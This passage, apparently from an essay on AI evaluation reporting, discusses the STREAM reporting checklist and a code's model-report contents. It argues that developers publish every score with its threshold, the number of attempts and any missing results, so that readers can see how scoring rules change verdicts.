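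McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and provides a statement for the report. They also stress that STREAM grades only the reporting. A report could satisfy every criterion while describing a poor test or a badly chosen rule.

Neither STREAM's checklist nor the code's list of contents for a model report has a separate entry for verdicts under different scoring rules. Developers could fill that gap without disclosing anything hazardous by publishing every score with its threshold, the number of attempts and any missing results. For M1 and M2, that would take 14 scores and a short explanation, and readers could then work out for themselves where changing the rule reverses the verdict.
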